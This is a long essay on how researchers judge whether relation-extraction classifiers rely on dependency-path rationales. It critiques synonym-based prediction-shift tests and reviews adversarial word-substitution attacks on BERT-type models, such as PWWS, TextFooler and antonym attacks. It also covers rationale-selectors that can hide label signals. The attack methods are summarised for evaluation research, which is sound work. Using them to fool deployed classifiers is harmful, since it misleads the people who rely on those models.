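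Even if annotators agree on which words matter, a model may use different ones. Kamp and colleagues tested four language models of similar size by removing everything except the rationale and measuring the change in the probability of the correct label. BERT tended to give the correct label a lower probability without the other words, while ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, tended to give it a higher one. So the same rationale can be fairly complete for one model but not for another. Part of the difference may come from how each model handles broken sentences.

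Training a model to attend to human rationales does not guarantee that it will use them either. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, to direct their attention weights towards the words in human rationales. For comparison, they also trained the models to attend to randomly chosen words, which often improved accuracy by about as much. Training on the human rationales moved the attention weights towards them but had little effect on the scores from SHAP, a feature attribution method.

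Human rationales helped against a strong misleading cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in a quarter of 500 training reviews, so that exclamation marks went with positive reviews and question marks with negative ones. They then tested BERT on reviews with the cue reversed. With ordinary training, BERT's F1 score was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the training methods raised it to 0.27 with human rationales, but only to 0.09 with random words. BERT still relied heavily on the punctuation, even with the human rationales.

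A single rationale is also a poor fit for texts with several independent pieces of evidence. A film review may praise the acting in one paragraph and call the film a masterpiece in another, and either passage is enough to show that the review is positive. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that human rationales may be incomplete for this kind of reason.

A single sentence can also contain evidence outside the rationale. Bunescu and Mooney describe a sentence in which a man creates terror at a camp by "killing, abusing and threatening the detainees". Each of the three verbs helps to place the detainees at the camp, and the parse gives six shortest paths between "detainees" and "camp". Their classifier used only one. If a tester keeps the path through "killing" fixed, the other two verbs are off-path words and can be edited. A classifier that relies on "abusing" may then change its label, even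 though "abusing" is as good evidence as "killing". A classifier that relies on all three verbs may keep its label because "killing" is still there, and the tester can't tell from the count that it also used the other two.

Extracting the rationale from the classifier avoids guessing which words the classifier ought to use. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, train one model to classify a text and score its words for relevance. They build on a three-part design in which a selector chooses the rationale, a classifier predicts the label from it, and a complement classifier tries to predict the label from the remaining words. If the complement classifier succeeds, the selector has missed useful evidence. This tests completeness directly and could catch a second piece of evidence that a human annotator had skipped.

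However, the extracted rationales differ from model to model, so two models may have different counts because one has a wider rationale or because its rationale happens to exclude words with many synonyms. Brinner and Zarrieß also report that their rationales agree better with human annotations than those of earlier systems, but this is evidence only that the rationales are plausible.

### What the path is good for

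The shortest path takes little work to find. Pyysalo and colleagues extracted one for 97 per cent of 31.8 million pairs of gene or protein mentions, far more than people could annotate. They accepted that their method would miss associations "for which the shortest path hypothesis does not hold", because they wanted to estimate which kinds of association are common in the literature and could do that without finding every association. Anyone with the same parser and settings can also reproduce the rationales exactly.

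More importantly for comparing models, the tester fixes the path before seeing any of them. Two classifiers are then tested on the same edited sentences with the same protected words, and nobody can adjust the rationale to favour one of them. This is an advantage over extracted rationales, but errors in the path still don't cancel out, because a missing word such as "succumbed" affects only the classifiers that use it.

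*Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) still assumes that the path typically contains the necessary information. Its method gives the path to a large language model, asks the model to simplify the sentence, and then uses both the path and the simplified sentence to extract the relation. This uses the path as a hint and does not test whether a model would rely on it when reading the original sentence.

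Research on how language models represent grammar does not answer that question either. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses a probe, a small program used to recover grammatical links from a model's internal numbers. In all five models studied, the probe did worse as the distance between the linked words grew, with most of the decline over the first few words. Paths in long biomedical sentences may include many such distant links. Even where a probe can recover a link, the model may not use it to choose a label.

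A path chosen by a rule therefore cannot replace the model's own rationale. The count measures how closely a classifier's labels agree with a linguistic hypothesis about where sentences state relations. When a label changes, either the classifier used a word it should have ignored or the hypothesis failed for that sentence. Someone would have to read the sentences to tell which, and this is possible because Su and colleagues released the edited test sets.

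## Do the edits keep the meaning?

The 2021 test assumes that replacing off-path words with synonyms leaves the correct label unchanged. Su and colleagues argue that an edited sentence "should express the same relation" as the original because the dependency path is still there. They do not report asking human readers to check this.

A label change is good evidence about off-path words only if the edited sentence still states the same relation and reads like ordinary text. If the relation has changed, the new label may be correct, and if the wording is strange, the classifier may be reacting to that instead. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call the first condition validity and the second naturalness.

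### Three edits from the 2021 paper

Two of the synonym edits that Su and colleagues print made PubMedBERT change its label. In one, the original reads "Instead, radiolabeled @CHEMICAL$ resulting from @PROTEIN$ hydrolysis were observed", and the edit replaces "Instead" with "Or else". "Instead" marks a contrast with an earlier sentence, while "or else" introduces an alternative or a threat. The edit doesn't change the words about the chemical and the protein, so the correct label stays the same. PubMedBERT's label may have changed because the model had learned to treat "Instead" as a clue, or because "Or else" is an odd way to begin a scientific sentence, and the change alone doesn't show which.

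In the other, "levels in N-38 neurons" becomes "levels in N-38 nerve cell". The meaning is right, but the missing plural makes the phrase ungrammatical. The sentence still contains all its original information about the relation, so the label change shows that PubMedBERT is sensitive to the form of the words. Running the model again with "nerve cells" would show whether the grammatical error caused the label change.

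The third edit changes "directly interacts" to "straight interacts". When biologists write that two proteins interact directly, they mean that no other molecule comes between them. "Straight" is a synonym of "directly" in another sense, as in going straight home, and it is too informal here. The edited sentence still states an interaction. If a classifier changed its label, it might have relied on "directly", or it might have failed on a phrase that no biologist would write. Su and colleagues use the edit to illustrate the procedure and do not say whether it changed any label.

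Su and colleagues found that training BioBERT on sentences with swapped words cut its F1 score on protein pairs from 81.0 to 75.4, and they concluded that such operations need checking before use. Yet the swap they print as an example, which changes "We further show" to "Further we show", is harmless. A few good examples are therefore weak evidence that a type of edit is safe.

### Why WordNet suggests the wrong word

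WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that says "I highly recommend it". The synonym of "recommend" in this sense is "commend". When "recommend" means to push for something, its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". A program that ignores senses puts all three words in one list, and a word picked at random from that list has the wrong sense two times out of three.

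This is worse in technical writing, because many technical terms are everyday words with a special meaning. WordNet's synonyms for "expression" include "look" and "face", neither of which makes sense in "gene expression".

Chiang and Lee measured how often the problem occurs in the output of PWWS, a program that attacks classifiers by searching WordNet for word replacements that make them give the wrong label. PWWS had replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 news texts, and the changes to each text had made a BERT classifier mislabel it. Only 20 per cent of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense. 75 per cent were synonyms in a wrong sense, and about 4 per cent were other forms of the same word, such as a noun made from a verb.

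These figures include some errors because a program, not human readers, estimated the sense of each word. They also come from replacements that PWWS selected for their effect on the classifier. The 2021 test picks synonyms at random, so it may preserve meaning more often. But Su and colleagues describe no step that checks the sense, and "straight interacts" suggests there was none.

Inflection causes further errors. WordNet stores words in their base form, so a program that looks up "neurons" gets "nerve cell" and has to restore the plural. Automatic grammar checks catch only some of these mistakes. Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form in 1,039 news texts. LanguageTool, a widely used grammar checker, reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

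Editing word by word can also change the meaning of multi-word terms. WordNet lists "wrinkle" as a synonym of "line", so a program could turn "cell line" into "cell wrinkle".

Many attacks try to filter out replacements that change the meaning by comparing numerical representations of the original and edited sentences. Chiang and Lee found that this hardly helps. Replacing words with their antonyms left the two sentences about as similar, by this measure, as replacing them with synonyms.

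### How readers judge synonym edits

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people to judge the output of two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both choose replacement words with similar numerical representations and do not use WordNet. For each attack and dataset, ten people rated each of 100 edited reviews that had fooled a classifier. The raters saw the original and edited text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and scored how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

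The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues consider acceptable. LanguageTool found more grammatical errors in the edited text than in the original for 50 per cent of TextFooler's edits and 32 per cent of GeneticAttack's. When people judged whether single sentences from film reviews were real or altered by TextFooler, they were right 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

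The paper that introduced TextFooler, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), had reported much better ratings. Its raters judged whether each edited text was similar to the original, and their average rating was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues think the difference is due to the question raters were asked, because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if a few changed words alter the meaning.

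Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people to judge word replacements from PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet. They showed 100 pairs of words on their own and another 100 within a short stretch of the text. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the replacement preserved the meaning averaged 3.83 without context and 2.70 with it. Only 13 per cent of the replacements shown in context scored above 5, "somewhat agree". Many WordNet synonyms that seem acceptable on their own therefore don't preserve the meaning when used in a sentence.

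A prediction-shift test only needs edits to preserve the correct label, which can stay the same even when the meaning changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they had 378 people classify original and edited reviews as positive or negative. People gave the correct label to 88.8 per cent of the originals and 74.8 per cent of the texts edited by PWWS, so most of these edits preserved the label. But across all nine attacks in the study, people identified 60.3 per cent of the edited texts as computer-altered.

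Synonym edits might change relation labels less often than sentiment labels. The words that carry sentiment can be anywhere in a review, while the 2021 test leaves the path unedited, and the path usually contains most of the information about the relation. None of these studies covers biomedical sentences, so the error rate in the 2021 test is unknown.

They also looked only at edits that had changed a classifier's label. An attack tries many replacements and keeps the ones that work, so it finds edits that change the meaning more often than a random choice would. Morris and colleagues showed how much the attacks depend on such edits by tightening TextFooler's filters until raters agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. On three sets of reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–93 per cent to 5–14 per cent. Part of this fall may be because the stricter filters left fewer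 words to choose from.

### How a few bad edits can dominate the count

The prediction-shift test picks synonyms at random but counts only the cases in which the label changed. If classifiers change their labels more often after edits that alter the meaning, these edits will make up a larger share of the count than of the test set.

Suppose a tester edits 1,000 sentences, and 100 of the edits are invalid because they change the relation or garble the sentence. If the classifier changes its label after 40 per cent of the invalid edits and 3 per cent of the valid ones, the invalid edits cause 40 label changes and the valid edits cause 27. The invalid edits, a tenth of the total, therefore account for about 60 per cent of the label changes.

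In general, if $v$ is the share of invalid edits, and the classifier changes its label after a share $a$ of the invalid edits and a share $b$ of the valid ones, the proportion of prediction shifts that come from invalid edits is

$$\frac{va}{va + (1-v)b}$$

With the same values of $a$ and $b$, this proportion is 21 per cent if 2 per cent of the edits are invalid and 77 per cent if 20 per cent are.

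Invalid edits can also distort a comparison between two models. Suppose extra training makes the classifier more tolerant of garbled text, so that it changes its label after 25 per cent of the invalid edits instead of 40, while its response to valid edits stays the same. The count falls from 67 to 52, or by 22 per cent, the same fall that Su and colleagues report for BioBERT on the chemical–protein sentences. Yet this classifier relies on off-path words in normal sentences as much as before. The published counts can't rule out this explanation.

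There is some evidence that bad edits are more common where the model's label changes. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), human annotators classified the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym replacement. The sentiment stayed the same for 85 per cent of the original texts, but for only 71 per cent of "vulnerable" versions, in which the replacement changed the model's label. The researchers had already altered the original texts to find these vulnerable versions, so the replacement may not be the only cause of the difference.

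Software testers call a reported failure a false alarm if it was caused by the edit. *AEON* (2022) presents a tool for filtering out false alarms. Before filtering, 500 automatically edited texts had average human ratings of 2.6 for consistency with the original and 2.9 for naturalness, both below the cutoff of 3.

### A stricter way to choose synonyms

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, combined WordNet with BERT. They wanted to know whether models that select their own rationales would select the same words after a harmless edit to a film review. Their program changes one noun, verb or adjective at a time:

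1. Hide the word and have BERT propose 30 words for the gap.
2. Collect the word's synonyms from WordNet, for all its senses.
3. Keep only words that are on both lists, and skip the edit if there are none.
4. Use the remaining word that BERT ranks highest.

Each list excludes poor substitutes that the other allows. BERT proposes words that fit the sentence, whether or not they mean the same as the original. Chiang and Lee found that of BERT's top 30 proposals for a hidden word, an average of only 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 were antonyms. WordNet excludes most of the proposals that are not synonyms. BERT excludes synonyms that do not fit the sentence, probably including "straight" before "interacts".

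Five graduate students each judged 20 edited reviews and found that 91 of the 100 kept the same sentiment. This is well above the ratings for the attacks, but Zheng and colleagues had an easier task because they were not looking for edits that would fool a model.

Some bad edits still pass both checks. One changes "volume" to "mass" in a review's phrase "accelerated speed and volume", using a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. Another changes "has" to "have" after a singular subject, probably because WordNet lists the base form of the verb and BERT proposes it too. A third changes "not so much bad as bland" to "not so often bad as bland".

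The 2021 test usually changes more than one word per sentence, which makes it more likely that at least one replacement is bad. If each replacement had a 91 per cent chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all were sound would be 75 per cent for a sentence with three replacements and 69 per cent for one with four. Hauser and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of successful attacks consist only of sound replacements. Typos also change the meaning more often as they become more frequent. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), people judged that 88 of 96 prompts kept their meaning and key information at the lowest rate of artificial typos, and 68 of 96 at the highest.

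### Text unlike the training data

Even an edit that preserves the meaning can produce text that the classifier has not learned to handle. An input is out-of-distribution if it does not come from the same distribution as the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why such inputs cause problems for tests of explanations.

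One thought experiment involves a BERT model that has learned to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure how much a word matters, a tester replaces it with a special symbol for a missing word and compares the two predictions. The symbol never occurred in the sentiment data, so the model hasn't learned how to classify it, and its prediction depends largely on other factors, such as the random numbers used to start training. The word's measured importance therefore depends partly on these factors, although people expect it to reflect only what the model learned from the data.

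Hase and colleagues accept that when a tester replaces part of the input to one trained model and its output changes, the replacement undoubtedly caused the change. Every prediction shift is likewise a real effect of an edit. But if the edit turns "directly interacts" into "straight interacts", the shift may be a poor guide to how the classifier uses "directly" in sentences people actually write.

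Replacing words with synonyms should cause fewer problems than deleting them. A sufficiency test may delete as much as 95 per cent of a text, while the 2021 test changes about 10 per cent of the words and leaves a complete sentence. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) supports the use of realistic edits. In that study, models that write altered versions of a text consistently produced input similar to the tested model's training data, and tests that used different models to write the edits agreed well with each other. Tests that replaced words in other ways were less consistent.

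However, a real word is not always a safer replacement than a blank. Hase and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, and compared five ways of filling the gaps. They used the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the edited text was to the model. The missing-word symbol was one of the two best methods. Averaging the predictions over real words suggested by a language model often gave an accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. These words did not have to be synonyms, so some of the loss may come from a change in meaning.

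Hase and colleagues propose including incomplete texts in training so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the classifier. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points. Contrastive pre-training may have a similar side effect, since it trains BERT on tens of thousands of sentences with WordNet replacements. A classifier trained on many phrases like "straight interacts" may keep its label because clumsy synonyms no longer disrupt it, whether or not it relies on the path.

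Hauser and colleagues observed such an effect when they fine-tuned BERT on texts in which they had replaced the most important words with loosely similar ones. TextFooler's success rate on restaurant and shop reviews fell from 90 to 30 per cent. Because the replaced words were the important ones, BERT is unlikely to have simply learned to ignore unimportant words.

### Edits written by language models

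Large language models can avoid many of these errors because they can rewrite a whole phrase and adjust the grammar around it. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to change one concept in a question, such as the gender of two job candidates, and tells it to leave everything else the same. But a model does not always follow such instructions, so the edits still need checking.

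Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, had a language model edit texts and used that model and a second one as judges. The edits to product reviews were meant to add or remove a negation without changing the opinion, for example by turning "doesn't work" into "fails". The judges did not know which text was the original. Both judges accepted 58 per cent of these edits, compared with 93 per cent of edits that changed the gender of the person in a short biography.

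The judges often disagreed with each other. Two language models rechecked the accepted edits and marked between 12 and 22 per cent as broken or as changing a fact, the opinion or its strength. This is more than the 10 per cent assumed in the example with 1,000 sentences.

A judge may also approve edits that change the meaning. To check for this, Tran (2026), in *perturber*, included edits that deliberately changed the content. The judge found the same meaning in 15 per cent of these edits, 74 per cent of word-level edits (which include typos and dropped words as well as synonyms) and 100 per cent of formatting changes.

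For ordinary paraphrases, the results can be much better. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a language model found only five failures among 2,400 paraphrases, and its ratings agreed well with those of human experts. But *SPARTA* (2025) searched for paraphrases that would make a model fail, and its judge was unreliable on these. When the researchers labelled 310 pairs by hand, they found that the judge had accepted many bad paraphrases, most of which it had given the top score. So even if most edits in a set keep the meaning, the few that change a label may not, and a prediction-shift test counts only those few.

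Human checks work best with precise questions. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers answered separate yes-or-no questions about meaning and naturalness. Their instructions listed changes that always alter the meaning, such as a flipped negation, a different degree of certainty, or a swapped subject and object, any of which could also change a relation label. When a paraphrase failed, the speaker corrected it so the researchers could keep the item.

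Researchers can also measure the effect of the remaining errors. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tested whether automatic reviewers notice when an edit makes a paper's reasoning unsound. Human raters judged 88 per cent of these edits correct. To account for the rest, the researchers compared how the reviewers responded to these edits with how they responded to edits that did not affect the reasoning.

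Klein used neutral synonym replacements as a placebo, to show how much a score moves when a text changes in a way that should not matter, and used that movement as a baseline for judging other edits. The prediction-shift test consists entirely of such replacements, but Su and colleagues treat the label changes they cause as evidence that the classifier relies on off-path words.

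## Does an unchanged label show reliance on the rationale?

Even if the shortest dependency path contains every word that matters and every synonym keeps the meaning, the prediction-shift test needs a third premise, that a classifier relied on the path if it gives the edited sentence the same label as the original. Su and colleagues argue that a model should predict the same label for both sentences if it uses the rationale. This is correct, since the edit leaves the path unchanged. But the test depends on the converse, that the model used the rationale if the label is unchanged, and a label can stay the same for other reasons.

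### Four toy classifiers

Take again the protein sentence "We further show that @PROTEIN$ directly interacts with @PROTEIN$ and Rpn4", with the two tags and "interacts" as its path. Imagine four classifiers, each of which applies a single rule:

- The verb rule reports an interaction if the verb on the path is on a list that includes "interacts" and "associates".
- The constant rule reports an interaction for every sentence.
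- The distance rule reports an interaction if there are at most five words between the two tags.
- The "show" rule reports an interaction if the sentence contains the word "show".

All four label the original sentence correctly. The table shows what happens to their labels after three kinds of edit. The off-path edit replaces "further", "show" or "directly" with a synonym, such as "demonstrate" for "show". The path synonym edit changes "interacts" to "associates". The opposite meaning edit changes "interacts with" to "avoids". This last wording is unnatural in biology, but the sentence clearly no longer states an interaction, so the correct label becomes "none".

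| Rule | Off-path synonym | Path synonym | Path verb of opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Same label | Same label | Changes to "none" |
| Constant | Same label | Same label | Same label (wrong) |
| Distance | Same label | Same label | Same label (wrong) |
| "Show" | Changes only if the edit replaces "show" | Same label | Same label (wrong) |

The verb, constant and distance rules have no prediction shifts here, so they all get the best possible count. Yet the verb rule depends entirely on the path, the constant rule ignores the sentence, and the distance rule would give the same label whatever the verb was. Replacing the verb with a synonym doesn't tell them apart either. Only replacing it with "avoids" does, because that changes the correct label.

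The test should detect classifiers like the "show" rule, but it may miss this one because it replaces only one word in a sentence this short. If it is equally likely to pick "further", "show" or "directly", it leaves "show" unchanged two times out of three.

A label change after replacing a word on the path with a synonym would also be hard to interpret. If the verb rule's list contained only "interacts", replacing that word with "associates" would change the label to "none", even though the rule depends only on the path.

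Su and colleagues draw their conclusion by comparing models, but a lower count shows that the path matters more only if the words on the path gain any influence that the off-path words lose. Suppose extra training turns the "show" rule into the distance rule. The count falls to zero, but the verb on the path has no influence before or after the training.

A model's F1 score can show that it isn't using the crudest of these rules, the constant rule. On the protein pairs in AIMed, that rule would have a recall of 100 per cent but a precision of only 17 per cent, for an F1 score of 29. The BERT models in the 2021 study scored between 81 and 83, so they clearly use information from the sentence, but the score doesn't show which information.

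### Cues that synonyms leave in place

A classifier can rely on off-path words and still have few shifts if it has more cues than it needs. Suppose it predicts an interaction whenever a sentence contains either "further" or "show". The test replaces one word at a time in the protein sentence, so at least one cue always remains and the label never changes. The shift count is therefore zero, even though the classifier does not use the path.

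Longer sentences have more replacements, but the same problem remains. Take a 40-word sentence in which 20 off-path words have synonyms. The test replaces four of them. If the label depends on one particular word among the 20, the chance of replacing it is 4/20, or 20 per cent. If either of two words is enough, the test has to replace both, and the chance of that is

$$\frac{4}{20} \times \frac{3}{19} \approx 3\%$$

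Redundancy can also hide the path's influence. If a classifier accepts either "directly" or "interacts" as a sign of interaction, it keeps its label when "straight" replaces "directly", and also when "avoids" replaces "interacts with". Each edit on its own suggests that the edited word doesn't matter. The tester would have to edit both words at once to see that the classifier depends on them.

Synonym replacement also leaves some features of a sentence unchanged, such as word order. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added pairs of invented tokens to film reviews and online comments, and labelled each text by the order of its two tokens. Neither token predicted the label by itself. BERT learned this and similar artificial rules, with an accuracy of at least 99.7 per cent on new texts that contained the tokens. If a relation classifier learned such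 a rule about the order of two words that have no synonyms, the prediction-shift test could not reveal it.

Sentence length is another cue. According to *A detailed error analysis of 13 kernel methods for protein–protein interaction extraction*, sentences with an interacting pair average 27.6 words, while those with a non-interacting pair average 37.2. Interacting pairs are also more common in sentences that mention fewer proteins. A classifier could gain accuracy by combining the verb with these cues. Replacing a word with a synonym rarely changes the sentence's length by more than a word or two ("Or else" for "Instead" adds one), and it never changes the number of proteins.

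Punctuation stays the same too, and Herrewijnen and colleagues found that BERT can come to rely on it heavily. Words that WordNet doesn't cover, such as "with", "and" and the names of other proteins, also stay the same. If a classifier learned to predict an interaction whenever a sentence mentions Rpn4, its prediction would never shift, even though it depends entirely on an off-path word.

### What happens when the evidence is removed

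Some trained classifiers are as insensitive to the evidence as these rules. In *Did the Models Understand Documents?*, Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023) tested six systems for document-level relation extraction, where the evidence for a relation may be spread over several sentences. The documents came from DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia texts with 96 types of relation.

To identify the evidence, annotators marked every word they relied on to infer each relation. People tend to stop looking once they have found enough evidence, so the annotators worked in turns. Each one hid the words already marked and tried to infer the relation from the rest of the document. If they could, they marked more words, and the next annotator checked again, until nobody had anything to add. In total, they marked 27,732 words for 7,342 relations in 699 documents.

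Chen, Chen and Zhou then edited the marked words in three ways. One of their examples is a text that gives the start date of the Second World War, with "starting at" as the evidence:

1. Masking hides all the evidence, so "starting at" becomes two blanks. The correct label is now "no relation".
2. An antonym replaces one evidence word, for example "ending" for "starting", or the edit adds "not" after a form of "be". The original relation no longer holds.
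3. A synonym replaces one evidence word, such as "beginning" for "starting". The relation stays the same.

In this example, the model correctly changed its label after the masking and kept it after the synonym. But it also kept the label "start time" for "ending at".

The edits covered only relations with a single chain of evidence, so that an antonym would change the correct label and a synonym would keep it. The table shows the percentage of each system's predicted relations that changed to "no relation" after words were masked or replaced with synonyms or antonyms. The antonym figures also include changes to a different relation.

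| System | Evidence masked | Antonym | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP (BERT) | 20.21 | 9.62 | 6.47 |
| ATLOP (RoBERTa) | 16.51 | 9.58 | 3.85 |
| DocuNet | 16.49 | 8.52 | 2.82 |
| EIDER | 14.24 | 7.22 | 2.12 |
| SSAN | 13.68 | 8.77 | 1.73 |
| KD | 10.77 | 4.54 | 1.28 |

With all the evidence masked, every system still predicted a relation in at least about four out of five cases. The systems that synonyms affected least also lost the fewest predictions under masking, and the two tests rank all six systems in the same order. A tester who took stability under synonyms as a sign of reliance on the evidence would therefore choose KD, which seems to rely on it least. KD also had the highest F1 score on the ordinary validation data, at 67.1, so the tester would not have spotted the problem from that score.

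Chen, Chen and Zhou conclude that the systems do well on synonyms because they are "hardly aware of rationales". If a label doesn't depend on a word, replacing that word won't change the label.

This is not a direct test of the prediction-shift count, because Chen, Chen and Zhou replaced words inside the rationale, while the 2021 test replaces words outside it. The matching order also rests on only six systems, which are not independent. Five use the same language model, RoBERTa, and later systems often use ATLOP's techniques. ATLOP with RoBERTa and DocuNet differ by only 0.02 percentage points in the masking column. Blanks also make a text unlike the training data, which may affect some systems more than others.

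The systems could also use entity names as a shortcut, which the 2021 test blocks. Given only the names of the two entities, they reached an F1 score of about 53, roughly 85 per cent of their usual performance. Replacing the original names with ones that never occurred in the training data reduced KD's score from 67.1 to 7.6. Classifiers for single sentences have the same weakness. Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, changed or masked the entities in sentences such as "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa". Replacing Leonardo with Barack Obama makes the sentence false, but it still states that he created the picture. Across the systems they tested, F1 scores fell by an average of 48.5 per cent.

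The models in the 2021 study see tags instead of these names, so they may depend more on the wording of the sentence than the document systems do. But nobody has tested this by masking the path in the 2021 test sentences.

### Labels that should change

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) distinguishes two opposite errors. A model is fickle if it changes its label when an edit leaves the correct label unchanged, and obstinate if it keeps its label when an edit changes the correct one. A prediction-shift test checks only for fickleness.

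One of their examples is a pair of questions about the difference between analog and digital systems. BERT correctly classified the questions as duplicates, with a probability of 92.2 per cent. When "sameness" replaced "difference" in one question, BERT still classified them as duplicates, and the probability rose to 97.6 per cent.

Reducing one error can increase the other. Chen, Ji and Evans trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, while randomly replacing words in the training sentences with synonyms. Attacks that looked for synonyms to change BERT's label then succeeded 11 per cent of the time, down from 36 per cent with ordinary training. But attacks that looked for an antonym that would leave the label unchanged succeeded 63 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent. For RoBERTa, the success rate fell from 31 to 10 per cent with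 synonyms and rose from 56 to 67 per cent with antonyms.

Some antonyms don't change the correct label, so not every success of the antonym attack is a real error. This affects the success rates themselves more than the increase between them, since the attack worked the same way on both versions of the model.

In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) found a similar trade-off with another training method, which slightly disturbs the numbers that represent each word. The method raised BERT's accuracy from 88.7 to 91.9 per cent on film reviews with misleading synonyms, but lowered it from 89.8 to 87.7 per cent on reviews that people had minimally rewritten to reverse the opinion. In one of the rewritten reviews, a viewer who loved the Muppets as a child complains that the film causes dizziness. BERT recognised this review as negative after ordinary training, but not after training with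 this method. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat the few negative phrases as noise.

Chen, Ji and Evans also showed that the trade-off is avoidable. They trained BERT to represent a sentence similarly to a copy with synonyms and differently from a copy with an antonym, which reduced the success of both attacks, to about 26 per cent for synonyms and 35 per cent for antonyms. The contrastive pre-training in the 2021 study never contrasts a sentence with a copy that has a different verb on the path, so it does not directly train BERT to use that verb. Su and colleagues report no test with antonyms, so their models may have become more obstinate as they became less fickle.

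### Depending on a rationale without being explained by it

Even a label that depends only on the rationale may have no sensible connection with the rationale's meaning. Zheng and colleagues show this with a thought experiment about systems that select their own rationales. They imagine training an ordinary classifier on whole film reviews. A selector then passes on the first word of a review if this classifier predicts a positive label, and the first two words if it predicts a negative one. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from the selected words alone.

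The second classifier can match the accuracy of the first by counting words. For a review that begins "The film", it receives "The" if the first classifier's hidden prediction is positive and "The film" if it is negative. Its label depends only on the rationale, so that label never changes when a tester keeps these words fixed and edits the rest of the review. Yet the rationale doesn't explain why the review is positive or negative, because the first classifier has already decided that in a way nobody can see.

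A selector could hide this better by choosing the three most positive words for a positive prediction and the three most negative words for a negative one. The rationale would look convincing, but the selector would still be using it to pass on a decision it had already made. Training another model to check that the unselected words contain no useful evidence wouldn't prevent this, because the selector could include all the real evidence in the rationale and still add its signal.

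Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found signs of this in trained systems. One system correctly predicted that a beer review was positive about the beer's appearance, but its rationale was only a full stop. This could happen if the selector selects full stops in positive reviews but not in negative ones. The predictor, which makes the prediction from the selected text, would then learn that a full stop means "positive", although full stops are equally common in both kinds of review.

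To show that selection can create such cues, they trained a selector to choose about 10 per cent of each review, without rewarding it for useful choices. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on its training data but did much worse on new reviews, so some of its success was probably memorisation. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58 per cent accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

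Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker to choose fragments, such as a full stop from a negative review, that would make the predictor give the wrong label. The attacker often succeeded against the standard system. When they trained the predictor to treat these fragments as uninformative, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50 per cent, and the selected rationales matched human annotations more closely.

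In the 2021 test, a grammatical rule picks out the path without access to the label, so the choice of path can't secretly encode the label. But a classifier can still use the path without relying on its meaning. For example, a classifier might report an interaction whenever the verb on the path ends in "s". Replacing off-path words with synonyms would never change its label, because it depends only on the path. Changing the verb to its opposite, "avoids", wouldn't change the label either, because "avoids" also ends in "s". The opposite verb therefore tests whether a classifier relies on the path's meaning, which is the kind of reliance most people would want from a rationale.

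A label can also stay the same while the rationale changes. Zheng and colleagues applied their synonym edits to two trained systems that select their own rationales, and kept only the edits that left the predicted label unchanged. One system selected different words after 33.5 per cent of these edits, and the other after 22.6 per cent. In the less stable system, about 70 per cent of the changes affected words other than the edited one, often five or more words away.

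These changes were hard to predict. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples of a system's choices, then tried to match rationales with original and edited sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

In all of these cases, the selection changed but the label didn't. This weakens the prediction-shift test's assumption that an unchanged label means unchanged reasoning. It doesn't prove that the system reasoned differently, since the predictor may have ignored the words that changed.

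### Editing the path as well

A better test would edit words both inside and outside the rationale. For each sentence, the tester could make one copy with a synonym off the path, one with a synonym on the path, and one with a new verb on the path that changes the correct label. Each copy should change the same number of words. A classifier that relies on the meaning of the path should change its label often for the new verb and rarely for the synonyms. The verb rule does this, while the constant and distance rules never change their labels.

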